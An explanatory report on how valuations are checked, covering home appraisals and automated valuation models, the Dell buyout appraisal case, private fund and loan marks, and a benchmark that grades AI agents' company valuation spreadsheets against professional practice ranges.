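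Some appraisers seem to go further than choosing weights and understate the features of comparable homes when they need to justify a high contract price. This makes the home for sale look more valuable by comparison. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* found signs of this by comparing the same appraiser's descriptions of the same home in different reports. Among highly leveraged borrowers, those with inconsistent reports were 9.8% more likely to fall seriously behind on their payments.

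### Racial differences in appraisals

FHFA also found that from 2013 to 2023, 8.1% of appraisals were below the contract price in majority-white areas, compared with 13.9% in majority-Black areas and 16.1% in majority-Hispanic or Latino areas. FHFA calls this difference a signal of potential bias. The gap between majority-white and majority-Black areas narrowed from 6.0 to 3.8 percentage points after a federal task force published a plan in 2022 to tackle appraisal bias, partly because low appraisals became more common in majority-white areas. FHFA doesn't claim that the plan caused the change, and its figures don't control for differences between applicants.

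Researchers at the Brookings Institution studied a different question, whether homes in Black neighbourhoods are worth less than similar homes elsewhere. Their report, *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods*, puts the loss at $48,000 per home in majority-Black neighbourhoods, or $156 billion in all. They say they don't know precisely what explains the loss, but they consider the result consistent with widespread anti-Black bias.

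Critics at the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, reran the analysis. In testimony to Congress, AEI (2022) argued that such studies confuse race with socio-economic status, including income, credit scores and marriage rates. Brookings researchers replied that AEI's tests left out the richest and poorest neighbourhoods, according to American Banker's *In debate over appraisal bias, rival researchers clash over key data*. The choice of controls is hard to settle with data alone. If past discrimination lowered a neighbourhood's incomes, controlling for income removes part of that discrimination's effect, which one side wants to measure and the other considers irrelevant to appraisers.

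Neither kind of study isolates the appraiser's judgment. If buyers pay less for homes in Black neighbourhoods, an appraiser who matches the market price passes any test against sale prices, even though the gap that Brookings measured remains. A low appraisal may mean that the appraiser undervalued the home or that the buyer overpaid. A better test would show appraisers the same house with different signs of the owner's race, much as the noise audit gave underwriters identical files.

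### Automated valuation models

An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a home's price from its recorded features and the prices of other homes. Some AVMs use regression, and others use decision trees or neural networks. Lenders and property websites have used them for many years, and millions of homes have sold in that time, so AVMs have a longer record of outcomes than almost any other AI system that makes financial estimates.

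Suppose a model values five homes and misses their sale prices by −12%, −3%, +1%, +4% and +25%. Developers would usually report some of these measures:

| Measure | Result | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 4% | How bad the worst misses are |
| Average absolute error | 9% | Whether one large miss caused it |
| Average error, or bias | +3% | Misses that cancel out |
| Share within 10% of the price | 60% | How far outside the others fall |

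Testers also report the hit rate, the share of homes for which the model gives an estimate, because skipping homes that are hard to value can improve a model's other scores.

AVMs can also use the asking price once an owner lists a home. Zillow, a US property website, publishes a median error of about 2% for homes on the market and about 7% for other homes, and the asking price probably explains most of that gap. To test how well a model values homes without the asking price, a tester should save its estimate before the listing appears.

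Valuations can also be tested by how well they predict loan defaults rather than sale prices. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Calem and colleagues (2018) found that appraisals seemed less informative about default risk than AVM estimates. Appraisals also matched the contract price more often at loan sizes where a slightly lower value would have raised the cost of mortgage insurance. An AVM can therefore be more useful to a lender than an appraiser, even if its estimates are further from sale prices.

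Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already waive the appraisal on many loans and rely on their own data and models instead. The share of loans with waivers was 28% in March 2026, below a peak of nearly 50%, according to AEI figures cited by the Appraisal Institute (2026), whose members lose work when appraisals are waived.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow also bought homes through its Zillow Offers business, which made cash offers to owners, carried out light repairs and resold the homes, usually within months. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November Zillow announced it would close the business. It wrote down its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and the business lost about $881 million over the year.

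Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. The company had to predict what a home would sell for several months later, and price growth slowed in the second half of 2021 after an exceptional rise. Zillow's published median error is little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are, because it compares estimates with sales at about the same time.

Sellers may also have had information that the model lacked. Suppose a model is unbiased and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6%, which gives a median absolute error of about 4%. The company offers the model's estimate for each home, and owners, who know what their homes are worth, accept only offers that are too high. The company then overpays by an average of 4.8% for the homes it buys. In practice, some owners accept less for a quick sale, which reduces the loss. Testing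 the model on all homes would not reveal this overpayment.

Managers may also have been at fault. Press reports said that managers raised offers above the model's figures in a drive to buy more homes, and shareholders sued over similar allegations. The market and the sellers alone are unlikely to explain Zillow's losses, because Opendoor, a larger rival, faced the same national slowdown and the same well-informed sellers but reported no write-down on that scale in the quarter. To distinguish a bad model from a bad decision to override it, an outsider would need the model's original estimate for every offer, including those that owners refused. Griffin and Tang had similar data for CDO ratings.

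### The US rule and newer models

Congress ordered quality controls for AVMs in 2010, and six federal agencies issued the final rule in 2024. It took effect on 1 October 2025. The rule applies to mortgage lenders, and to firms that package mortgages into securities, when they use a model to decide the value of a borrower's main home. They must have policies and controls that:

- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
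- protect against manipulation of data
- avoid conflicts of interest
- require random testing and review
- comply with anti-discrimination law

The rule sets no maximum error and leaves the design of the tests to each firm. A lender could therefore report a low error that the model achieved because its inputs included asking prices. Using sale prices to test for discrimination has the weakness described above, since a model trained on prices will reproduce any bias buyers have.

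Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, tested several language models on housing data from different countries. The models made meaningful use of features such as a home's size, and did better when they were shown sales of similar homes nearby. Conventional machine learning still predicted prices more accurately. The language models were also overconfident, as their price ranges contained the actual price less often than they should have. These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the accuracy results may be out of date. A lender could repeat the test on a newer model by asking for a 90% range for each home before it is listed, then counting how many sale prices fall within the ranges.

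## Company valuations: opposing experts, courts and fund managers

A home appraiser can usually find a similar home that sold recently, but few companies have such a close match. People who value whole companies therefore rely more on forecasts, which can differ enormously. These differences become public when shareholders go to court over the price of a buyout.

Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, lets shareholders reject the price in a merger and ask its Court of Chancery to set the "fair value" of their shares, a process called appraisal. The judge values the company as an independent, continuing business on the date the merger closed, excluding any gain from the merger itself. Each side usually pays an expert to propose a value. The judge has to arrive at a number however weak the evidence is, unlike in most lawsuits, where a party that fails to prove its case loses.

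### Two experts and one computer maker

In October 2013, Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake bought the computer company Dell for $13.75 a share, and some shareholders asked a court to appraise their shares. *Dell, Inc. v. Magnetar Global Event Driven Master Fund Ltd* (Valihura, 2017), the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in the case, reports that the shareholders' expert, Bradford Cornell, valued the shares at $28.61 each and the company's expert, Glenn Hubbard, at $12.68. Across about 1.77 billion shares, the two valuations differed by about $28 billion.

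Both professors used discounted cash flow, but with different assumptions:

| Assumption | Cornell, for the shareholders | Hubbard, for the company | Trial judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit forecast | Half lenders' forecast, a quarter each cautious and hopeful | Cautious, then lowered | Half lenders' forecast, half Hubbard's |
| Extra return for holding shares | 5.50% | 6.41% | 6.11% |
| Long-run growth | 1% | 2% | 2% |
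| Long-run tax rate | 21% | 35.8% | 21% |
| Deductions from cash | None | $10.25 billion | $4.85 billion |
| Value per share | $28.61 | $12.68 | $17.62 |

The profit forecasts mattered most. Silver Lake had prepared one for its lenders, and the directors who negotiated the sale had hired Boston Consulting Group to make others. The consultants' cautious forecast assumed Dell would achieve 25% of the cost savings management hoped for, and their hopeful forecast assumed 75%. The trial opinion, Laster (2016), *In re: Appraisal of Dell Inc.*, shows the same 2017 revenue in both, but profits before interest, tax and amortization of $3.82 billion in the cautious forecast and $5.50 billion in the hopeful one. Cornell gave weight to the hopeful forecast even though it implied higher profit margins than Dell or its main competitors had ever achieved.

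The experts also disagreed about Dell's cash. Cornell added all $6.2 billion of Dell's net cash to the value of the business. Hubbard first subtracted $10.25 billion for cash Dell needed day to day, cash it couldn't freely use, and taxes it might owe. That deduction was worth $5.81 a share, more than a third of the gap between the two experts' valuations.

Not every assumption favoured the expert's client. Cornell used a lower growth rate than Hubbard, which reduced Cornell's valuation. Someone checking one input at a time can therefore miss a slant in the final figure, or see one that isn't there.

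The trial judge, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, chose among the inputs and ran the calculation himself. He got $16.43 with Hubbard's version of the cautious forecast and $18.81 with the lenders' forecast, and averaged them to get $17.62. That value was 28% above the deal price, which he gave no weight.

### Hired experts and neutral ones

The gap between Cornell and Hubbard was 77% of their average. The 42 investors who valued a share for the asset management firm described earlier differed less, by a median of 41%, even though they had only a one-page description and the Dell trial had more than 1,200 exhibits. The investors had no client who would gain from a high or low valuation.

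In appraisal cases, which side hired an expert largely predicts whether the expert's valuation will be above or below the deal price. The trial judge cited a review of Delaware decisions in which the median valuation was 16% below the deal price for company experts and 78% above it for shareholder experts. Shareholders probably sue more often when the deal price looks low, which could explain why their experts' valuations exceed it, but not why the company's experts value the same companies below it.

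Opposing experts can be far apart even when both are honest, because each side chooses its own. Suppose six neutral valuers would put a share at $12, $13, $14, $15, $16 and $26. Two picked at random would differ by $5.33 on average. But if each side interviews all six and hires the one whose figure helps it most, the court hears $12 and $26. The midpoint is $19, which five of the six valuers would consider too high.

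Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration, since an expert who adds $10 to an estimate adds $5 to the result. Averaging the estimates of two opposing hired experts removes bias only if both slant their figures by the same amount. At the review's median figures, the midpoint would be 31% above the deal price, and there is no reason to think companies are typically worth that much more than their buyers pay.

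Incentives explain only part of the range. In October 2012, a year before the buyout, JPMorgan used discounted cash flow to value Dell for its directors. It got $20 to $27 a share from a management forecast and $9.50 to $11.50 from the lowest Wall Street forecast. The future of the personal computer was hard to predict, and an expert could reach either end of the range by choosing a different forecast.

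### The case for the deal price, and against it

In December 2017 the Supreme Court reversed Laster's valuation. He had reasoned that investors fixated on quarterly results had pushed Dell's share price too low, and that the low price had anchored the bidding. The justices found no evidence for this. More than 30 analysts followed Dell, over 5% of its shares changed hands each week, and the price rose 13% on the day news of the talks came out. Analysts knew about Michael Dell's long-term plan and doubted it would work.

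Laster had also objected that the bidders were all investment firms, which set their bids by working back from the return they want, about 20% a year. If a share will be worth $30 in five years, an investor who accepts 11% a year would pay $17.80 for it now, but one who wants 20% would pay only $12.06. In practice, buyout firms borrow much of the price at lower rates, which lets them pay more. The justices replied that every disciplined buyer requires a return, and they saw no rational connection between the type of buyer and the fairness of the price.

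The appeal judges concluded that the deal price deserved "heavy, if not dispositive, weight". They sent the case back rather than setting a value themselves. They declined to presume that a deal price is always fair, and accepted that a discounted cash flow valuation can help when a company has had no proper sale.

The main argument for trusting a market price is that buyers lose their own money when they are wrong. Dell's bankers contacted 67 possible buyers after the first agreement. If the shares were worth $17.62, a rival could have bid $14.50, covered the fee of up to $450 million for breaking that agreement, and still gained about $5 billion. Blackstone, another investment firm, sent about 40 people to examine the company and then withdrew, citing a 14% fall in computer sales and a $700 million cut in Dell's own profit forecast.

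The lack of a higher bid for Dell is weaker evidence of a fair price than it seems, because the buyer was its founder, who knew the company better than anyone. Any rival thinking of outbidding him had to wonder what he knew. A founder can also choose to buy when the share price is low. The justices answered that Michael Dell had cooperated fully with rival bidders, and that nobody had identified a bidder who stayed away because they worried about what he knew.

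Both courts agreed that the market evidence ruled out Cornell's valuation of $28.61 a share. They disagreed about whether the market could have underpriced the company by a few dollars a share, which is much harder to determine. Almost any buyer would pursue a gap of $15 between price and value, but a gap of $2 might not cover the cost and risk of investigating it.

### Startup shares in mutual funds

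A private company has no daily share price, so each fund that owns its shares reports its own estimate of their value, called a mark. Investors buy and sell shares of a mutual fund at a price based partly on these marks. A high mark improves the fund's reported performance and can raise the manager's fees.

Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, in *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*, compared the values funds reported for 334 securities of 199 private companies from 2010 to 2018. They compared values only for the same class of share, so differences in contract terms could not explain the gaps. Across fund families (groups of funds under one manager), the standard deviation of the values averaged 9.6% of their mean. If two families valued a share at $19 and $22, this figure would be 10.3%. It exceeded 24.8% in one case in ten.

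Within a fund family, the figure was only 0.1%, probably because a central committee sets the values. Valuations from twenty funds in the same family therefore amount to a single opinion.

The fund families agreed with each other much more closely than the insurance underwriters did in the noise audit, but many of them were relying on the same earlier figure. Funds left 46% of marks unchanged from one quarter to the next, and 38% of marks equalled the price at which the company sold new shares in a funding round.

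The price in the next funding round is then a test of the marks. In 96 such rounds, the price rose by an average of 47% and fell only six times. Funds that held the shares earned about 0.4% more than expected over the following ten days, as they raised their marks. But companies find it easier to raise money when they are doing well, and the study covers a technology boom, so the sample provides little evidence about marks on failing companies.

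One exception was SoloPower, a solar company that Firsthand Technology Value Fund valued at more than four times what it had paid. In December 2010, SoloPower sold new shares at the same price as in its previous round, and the fund cut its valuation by more than 70%.

In the journal version of the study, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues (2023) tested whether access to information, fear of lawsuits or a wish to manage reported values best explained how fund families set their marks. The results favoured access to information, since families with larger private holdings or better access to information updated their marks more often when there was no public news.

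Funds can also share a mistake. Startups often sell new shares that are paid before the older ones if the company does badly. Suppose a company has a million older, junior shares and sells a million senior ones for $10 each, with the senior shares entitled to $10 each before the junior ones get anything. The company is equally likely to be worth $24 million or $8 million. At $24 million, every share gets $12. At $8 million, the senior shares get $8 each and the junior ones get nothing. The senior shares are therefore worth $10 on average and the junior ones $6, so funds that value both at $10 overstate the junior shares by two-thirds.

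Agarwal, Barber and colleagues found in *Do investors overvalue startups?* that mutual funds valued junior shares 43% higher than a model that allows for this ranking. Yasuda, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), presenting the same study, reported that the overvaluation shrank after funding rounds at a lower price and near a stock market listing, when all classes usually convert into the same shares. The 43% depends on the model, although the researchers report that changing its assumptions did not overturn the result.

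### Loans with several lenders

Private credit funds lend directly to companies and then estimate each loan's value, called a mark, usually as a percentage of the amount owed. In the US, many of these funds are business development companies (BDCs), which publish their marks every quarter. According to S&P figures in Semafor's *The dartboard valuations behind risky debt*, 37% of the loans are held by more than one BDC, so outsiders can compare different funds' marks for the same loan.

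Most of them are close. Financial Advisor's *Flawed Valuations Threaten $1.7 Trillion Private Credit Boom* reports an analysis in which funds holding the same debt differed by at least 3% in one case in ten. KBRA's *Private Credit* (2024) also found minimal differences, apart from isolated examples. But a healthy loan is worth about 100% of what the borrower owes, so lenders can agree on it without much judgment. The harder cases are loans in trouble, such as one to Lithium Technologies. CreditSights, a research firm, gives three lenders' marks:

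| Lender | End of March | End of June |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs BDC | 93 | 50 |
| Hercules Capital | 89 | 53 |
| Sixth Street Specialty Lending | 91 | 77 |

In March the three lenders' marks were within 4 points of one another, and three months later they were 27 points apart. All three would have scored well on a test of agreement in March, but soon afterward two of them cut their marks by more than a third.

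Managers may value the same loan differently because some want to flatter their results or because some know more. Jang and Kim's *Valuation Discipline in Private Credit* found evidence for the second explanation. In uncertain times, lead lenders got better appraisals because they learned about the borrower while renegotiating the loan. According to Swedroe's summary of the study, outside appraisers did not appear to favour long-standing clients when several clients held the same loan. Houlihan Lokey's *Understanding Fair Value in Private Credit* (2026) gives the example of two managers with the same loan, only one of whom has received the borrower's latest audited accounts. Houlihan Lokey sells valuations, so it has some interest in an innocent explanation for the differences.

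Other marks are harder to explain by missing information. When the credit-services company Progrexion filed for bankruptcy one June, it estimated in court papers that its top-ranking creditors would get back 89% of their money. Later that month, according to Financial Advisor, Prospect Capital marked its senior loan to the company at 100. Dubitsky's *Warning* lists ten loans marked at 100 although the borrower had defaulted on another loan. Each of these marks needed an explanation, but they may have been right, since a well-secured loan can be repaid in full when a weaker one is not.

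Investors also judge the value of listed BDCs' loans when they trade the funds' shares. Morningstar's *Ignoring Reality or Overreacting?* reports that these shares trade below the managers' stated asset values, and interprets the discount as the market's view that the loans are worth less. The discount is only a rough grade for the managers' valuations because it also reflects the funds' fees and debts.

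### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

SEC examiners made the valuation of hard-to-sell assets a priority in 2025, according to Vigilant (2025). Alvarez & Marsal's *SEC's Private Markets Roundtable* (2026) lists the main concerns at an SEC meeting that March, including outdated marks and advisers who value their own assets. In September 2026, SEC staff issued a statement reminding funds to compare their models' results with market evidence, such as sales of similar loans. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026) notes that the statement created no new duties, and that recent SEC cases have also examined whether firms followed their own stated methods and kept records to support their decisions.

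BDO's *SEC Enforcement* describes one such case. The SEC did not accept that an investment adviser's loans were still worth their original price just because it had held them for only 30 to 60 days, since investors had begun to demand higher yields. The adviser had already repaid its funds about $5 million. The case shows that a stale mark can cost investors money, but neither it nor the staff statement shows how common bad marks are. *The worry hanging over private credit* (Dimauro, 2026) reports investors' allegations that some of the largest managers inflated their marks, but these don't show how common bad marks are either.

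Comparing fund managers' marks may soon become less informative. A Deloitte survey found that AI use is rising fast among fund groups (Randall, 2026, *Private market valuation practices under pressure as AI use surges*). If several managers rely on the same AI system, their marks could converge without becoming more accurate.

### A ruling, a market price or a later sale

A judge has to give reasons and can ask what a valuer should have known at the time. But the Dell ruling came two and a half years after the buyout, and its reversal came a year and a half later. The Supreme Court also acknowledged that the same judge might reach a different value if the parties presented the same facts differently, the kind of noise Ashton's repeat session measured in auditors. Nobody can work out the average error of such rulings, because there is no truer figure to compare them with.

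A market price arrives sooner and combines many opinions, so it is a good check for large errors. However, market prices are least available for the assets where that check would be most useful. PIMCO's *Daily Pricing Is Not Daily Liquidity* points out that two lenders' marks on the same loan can differ by 10 points partly because nobody has to trade at either figure. Requiring managers to publish marks every day would not change that.

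A later sale or repayment shows what an asset brought in, but it can come too late to grade the original judgment. Dell bought the data storage company EMC before Dell's shares returned to the stock market in 2018, so their price then is weak evidence of what Dell was worth in 2013. Loans are easier to grade because the contract fixes what the borrower owes. But a lender can give a struggling borrower more time, so the most doubtful valuations may take the longest to check.

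A researcher could reduce this problem by following every loan that several funds held on one date, including those the lenders later extended, until the borrower repaid or defaulted. If lenders recovered 60% on a loan like the one to Lithium, the June mark of 50 would have been closer than the mark of 77, but perhaps by luck. Luck would matter less over several hundred shared loans, and managers who habitually marked too high would stand out.

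## AI-built valuation models graded against the range of professional practice

Waiting for borrowers to repay takes years, and a developer who wants to know which of two AI systems values companies better needs an answer sooner. Marking each system by how close it comes to an expert's valuation of the same company is faster, but when Lu and colleagues tested professionals this way in July 2026, most of them failed. The researchers then built a benchmark called GAUGE, which compares some of an AI system's figures with a practice range, the span of values that professionals use.

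### Professionals marked against one another

The researchers had 137 spreadsheet models of 65 companies, with two or three per company, each by a different analyst. They treated one model as the answer key, graded another model of the same company against it on up to nine figures, and then swapped the two. A revenue forecast counted as correct if it was within 5% of the key, a discount rate within half a percentage point, and a share price within 10%. A model's score was the fraction of its figures that were correct.

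In the 108 comparisons with at least three figures to grade, the median score was 0.33, and 92.6% of the scores were below 0.70. Making every tolerance four times as wide raised the median to 0.80, but a third of the scores were still below 0.70. With tolerances that wide, a share price 40% away from the answer key counted as correct, so the test would have caught few real mistakes.

Two analysts' discount rates typically differed by 1.47 percentage points, and their share prices by 25%. One pair in ten differed by more than 3.74 points in the discount rate, and one in ten by more than 107% in the share price, although the 107% figure comes from only 17 pairs.

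| Figure | Within normal tolerance | Within triple tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
| Extra return for holding shares | 42% | 81% |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Beta (how strongly the share moves with the market) | 27% | 67% |
| Long-run growth | 27% | 47% |
| Share price | 24% | 53% |
| Discount rate (WACC) | 13% | 56% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that analysts agree less on figures that are further from anything they can look up. The top of the table supports this, since anyone can look up the yield on government bonds. The order of the other rows depends partly on the tolerances. With the tolerances tripled, analysts agree on the discount rate more often than on long-run growth, and almost as often as on revenue.

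*Resolving Estimation Ambiguity* (2024), a study of stock analysts' valuation models, helps explain the gaps in the discount rate. Analysts use the same formula but measure beta over different past periods and assume different extra returns for holding shares. Disagreement about the discount rate accounted for as much of the variation in valuations as disagreement about future cash flows. These choices varied with the analyst rather than the firm, so they look more like personal habits than firm policy.

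The dates of the models explain little of the differences between them, because the median score was still 0.33 when both analysts had used accounts from the same year. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes reasonable choices with differences in purpose and quality. Some of the differences may be mistakes. Green, Hand and Zhang (2016), in *Errors and questionable judgments in analysts' DCF models*, examined 120 DCF models from US brokers' reports and estimated that the median model contained three errors and four questionable judgments. Whether the differences are mistakes or reasonable choices, one analyst's model makes a poor answer key, but a range collected from many models will include their mistakes.

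### How GAUGE marks a workbook

The benchmark draws on 1,001 professional models of 922 companies, licensed from a commercial data provider. The researchers turned 196 of them into tasks. The AI agent receives three years of a company's accounts and any guidance from its management, but no analysts' forecasts. It has up to 30 minutes, without internet access, to build a spreadsheet with linked financial statements and a DCF valuation. It also has to write a short investment memo and list the source of each key assumption.

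The marking scheme has 56 items, each worth 0 (fail), 1 (pass) or 2 (excellent). The average leaves out items that don't apply to a company. Code marks 29 items, such as whether the balance sheet balances, and can award only a fail or a pass. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, marks 23 items against a written rubric, such as whether the revenue forecast rests on prices and volumes. It marks each item five times and the most common mark counts, with ties going to the lower mark.

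Numerical rules cover the other four items. The rule for the discount rate uses two ranges. The first is the rate in the professional's model of the same company, plus or minus 3.74 percentage points, a gap that only one pair of analysts in ten exceeded. The second is the range of discount rates in the industry, excluding the top and bottom tenth. A rate within both ranges earns 2. A rate outside their overlap by no more than half the overlap's width earns 1.

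Suppose the professional used 9% and the industry range is 7% to 11%. The first range is 5.26% to 12.74%, so the overlap is 7% to 11%. The near band is 5% to 13%. An agent that uses 11.5% scores 1.

The marks convert to points, with 0 for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent. GAUGE averages the points within small groups of related items, then averages the groups within each of five categories, and finally averages the categories:

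score before caps = average of the five category scores

final score = the lower of the score before caps and the lowest cap that applies

The caps exist because some faults make a model unusable however good the rest of it is:

| Fault | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| A forecast depends on information from a later date | 35 |
| The balance sheet does not balance | 40 |
| The cash flow statement does not match the balance sheet | 45 |
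| More than 10% of forecast cells contain typed numbers instead of formulas | 50 |
| An assumption cites a spreadsheet cell that is empty or missing | 50 |
| The company's segments do not add up to its total | 55 |
| A circular calculation remains unresolved | 60 |
| The step from the value of the business to the value of its shares is wrong or missing | 60 |

An invented workbook shows how the score works. These are its marks for valuation, one of the five categories:

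| Group | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| DCF calculation | Three code checks passed: 60, 60, 60 | 60 |
| Discount rate | 11.5%, in the near band: 60. Mix of debt and equity excellent: 100 | 80 |
| Value per share | Calculation passed: 60. Share count passed: 60 | 60 |
| Testing the result | No test of prices or volumes: 0. Valuation ratios in the near band: 60. Range of values shown: 60 | 40 |

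The four groups average 60. If the other categories score 60 for reading the inputs, 56 for construction, 39 for forecasting and 70 for communication, the overall average is 57. But suppose that in one forecast year the two sides of the balance sheet differ by 0.3% of total assets. The limit is 0.1%, so the final score is 40. (The fault also caps the construction category at 30, which makes no difference here.)

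The cap lowered a real workbook's score even more, from 69.6 points to 40. The model DeepSeek v4-flash had valued the phone company Verizon and passed 24 of 25 items, but the workbook's balance sheet failed to balance by more than a fifth of total assets in every forecast year. Its own page of checks showed "FAIL" five times.

An agent's overall score is its average across all its tasks, and a run that produces no usable workbook scores zero. Doubao 2.1-pro averaged 40.6 on the 12 workbooks it finished, but its other 36 tasks scored zero, so its overall score was 10.2.

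### How far the ranges depend on one author

Three of the four numerical rules still rely on one professional's workbook. For the discount rate, this often makes little difference. In the example above, the professional's 9% had no effect because the industry range was narrower than the range around that figure. If the professional had used 12%, the full-mark range would have started at 8.26% instead of 7%, and an agent that used 7.5% would have earned a pass instead of full marks.

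The author has more influence on the other two rules. One compares valuation ratios, such as share price to earnings, with those in the author's model and gives full marks within 20%. Two professionals typically differ by 25% on the share price alone, so many would miss full marks against each other unless their earnings forecasts differed in the same direction. The other compares the forecast profit margin with the author's figure, which is hidden from the agent, and gives full marks within 1.5 percentage points or 8% of that figure. It grades against a single expert, with partial marks for near misses. The fourth rule only checks whether the agent gave the company's segments different profit margins.

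These rules have little effect on the rankings. A typical finished workbook had only one item they could score. Removing the rules produced an order of agents with a rank correlation of 0.965 with the original, while removing the LLM judge's items produced one of 0.683. GAUGE is therefore mostly a combination of code checks and rubric marks, even though the argument for it is based on practice ranges.

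### Testing the ranges and the judge

To test the ranges, the researchers rebuilt them without a given company's data and checked whether they contained the figures professionals had used for that company. The industry range for the discount rate contained 82.4% of those figures. Much of this result follows from how they built the range. If it leaves out the top and bottom tenth of an industry's values, it should contain about 80% of new values from similar companies, whether or not those values are sensible.

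A price range running from the lowest to the highest value in one professional's workbook contained only 53.8% of the prices that other professionals had reached for the same company. Because there were only 39 prices, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38.5% to 68.6%. A looser version of the range contained 91.2%. The scoring rules use valuation ratios rather than this price range, so these results are weak evidence of how well those rules work.

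A very wide range would contain nearly every professional's figure, so Lu and colleagues also checked whether their ranges excluded bad ones. They moved each real assumption, such as a discount rate, up and down by a multiple of the typical gap between two analysts. When they moved discount rates by twice that gap, or 2.94 percentage points, 57.9% of the results fell outside the industry ranges. In the formula from the start of this report, with growth of 2%, raising the discount rate from 8% to 10.94% cuts an asset's value by about a third. The ranges therefore exclude extreme figures but still include many that would change the valuation substantially.

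The looser price range did worse, even though the researchers moved share prices much further. They moved prices by multiples of a gap that only about one comparison in ten exceeded. The range rejected none of the prices they moved down by twice that gap, and only 38.5% of those they moved up by the same amount.

The LLM judge performed better. Three experts marked 460 of its items, and its marks matched their consensus 86.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 89.4% of the time. On valuation items, the judge matched the consensus 82.9% of the time. The researchers received only summary figures, so they could not examine individual disagreements.

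The judge comes from Anthropic, which also made the two top-scoring agents. To check for favouritism, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol mark 96 of the workbooks again. It gave the same mark 73.5% of the time and was about 5 points stricter on average. It was almost equally strict with Anthropic's models and the rest, and it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, ahead of itself. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, though the two language models may still share a bias toward certain kinds of spreadsheet.

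### People and agents on the same tasks

The researchers recruited 12 senior analysts, 18 junior analysts and 25 finance students, and gave each of them three GAUGE tasks. People had the same inputs as the agents but no 30-minute limit, and typically took between three and five hours per task. Each of the 24 agents attempted the same 48 tasks once. The table shows the three human groups and six of the agents:

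| Group or agent | Construction items passed | Judgment items passed | Finished workbooks with a capping fault | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 92.5% | 88.9% | 17% | 88.3 |
| Junior analysts | 85.8% | 59.1% | 55% | 66.0 |
| Students | 65.7% | 45.2% | 74% | 43.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 78% | 10% | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 68% | 17% | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86% | 73% | 46% | 46.5 |
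| Kimi k2.7-code | 86% | 59% | 47% | 41.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 53% | 54% | 36.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 21% | 76% | 9.3 |

The lowest senior score was 83.8, and the highest junior score was 76.6. A valuation test should reward experience, so this ordering supports the benchmark. But the participants came from the same commercial network as the professional workbooks, so the seniors may have scored well partly because they shared that network's conventions. The ordering also doesn't show that the seniors' valuations were closer to what the companies were worth.

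The human totals are hard to reconcile with the published rules. More than half of the items are code checks, which earn at most 60 points each. A workbook with the highest possible mark on all 56 items would score 70 for reading the inputs, 69 for construction, 97 for forecasting, 85 for valuation and 73 for communication, an average of about 79. Leaving out items that don't apply can raise that average by only a few points. Every senior analyst scored higher. Either the paper omits a scoring step, or the researchers used a different scale for people.

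This affects the paper's main comparison, which places the best agent below every senior and 15 of the 18 juniors. On pass rates, however, which don't depend on the conversion to points, Claude Fable 5 matched the seniors on construction and fell between the juniors and the seniors on judgment. Pass rates don't distinguish adequate work from excellent work, so the juniors may have done better on some items than these figures suggest.

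All 24 agents passed more construction items than judgment items, with a median gap of 26 points. Seniors had a gap of 3.6 points, so judgment items are not much harder for everyone. But juniors had a gap of 26.7 points, about the same as the typical agent. The judgment items also include some mechanical work, such as copying past revenue correctly, which may make the agents' judgment look better than it is.

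Agents did standard calculations well but rarely adapted them to the company. They defined free cash flow correctly in 98% of cases, but separated spending on maintaining equipment from spending on expansion in only 2%. In one workbook, Claude Fable 5 valued the industrial company Emerson at $99.13 a share and attributed 74.2% of the business's value to the years after the forecast. It tested how the valuation would change with the discount rate and long-run growth, but not with sales volumes, prices or costs. The judge gave it zero for that item on all five votes.

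The agents' discount rates were also suspiciously round. About 40% were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in professional workbooks. Even so, the agents' rankings of companies by discount rate agreed with a professional's about as well as two professionals' rankings agreed with each other. The agreement was loose in both cases, with a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.42 between agents and professionals and 0.38 between two professionals.

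The test conditions probably understate what some models could do. The researchers switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, wherever they could. They could not switch it off for Claude Fable 5, so it could reason at length when many of its competitors could not. This may partly explain its 3.8-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8.

### Does a practice range reward conformity?

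A program could earn full marks for most discount rates by looking up the middle of the industry's range, without reading the company's accounts. An agent that found an unusual risk and used 14% would get zero in the example above, even if 14% was right, because the numerical rules score only the figure and not the explanation. In 2006, an analyst who expected the crash would have lost marks if graded against the range of mortgage default forecasts common in the profession.

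Two of Lu and colleagues' experiments show that an AI system can learn the range without becoming a better analyst. First, they gave an agent tables of typical assumptions for each industry, which raised its valuation score by 4.0 points. Then they fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further, on 146 examples of Claude Opus 4.8 building workbooks for other companies. They compared its scores on 15 tasks before and after:

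| Part of the score | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | +8.4 | +1.8 to +14.9 |
| Assumptions | −4.9 | −8.9 to −0.6 |
| Overall | −0.8 | −3.6 to +2.0 |

In both experiments, the gains were mainly on the items that use practice ranges. The paper concludes that an agent learns from the data "where professional numbers live, not the judgment that surrounds them". Fifteen tasks are too few to measure the size of the effect, but a model that had learned to give typical answers would be expected to show this pattern.

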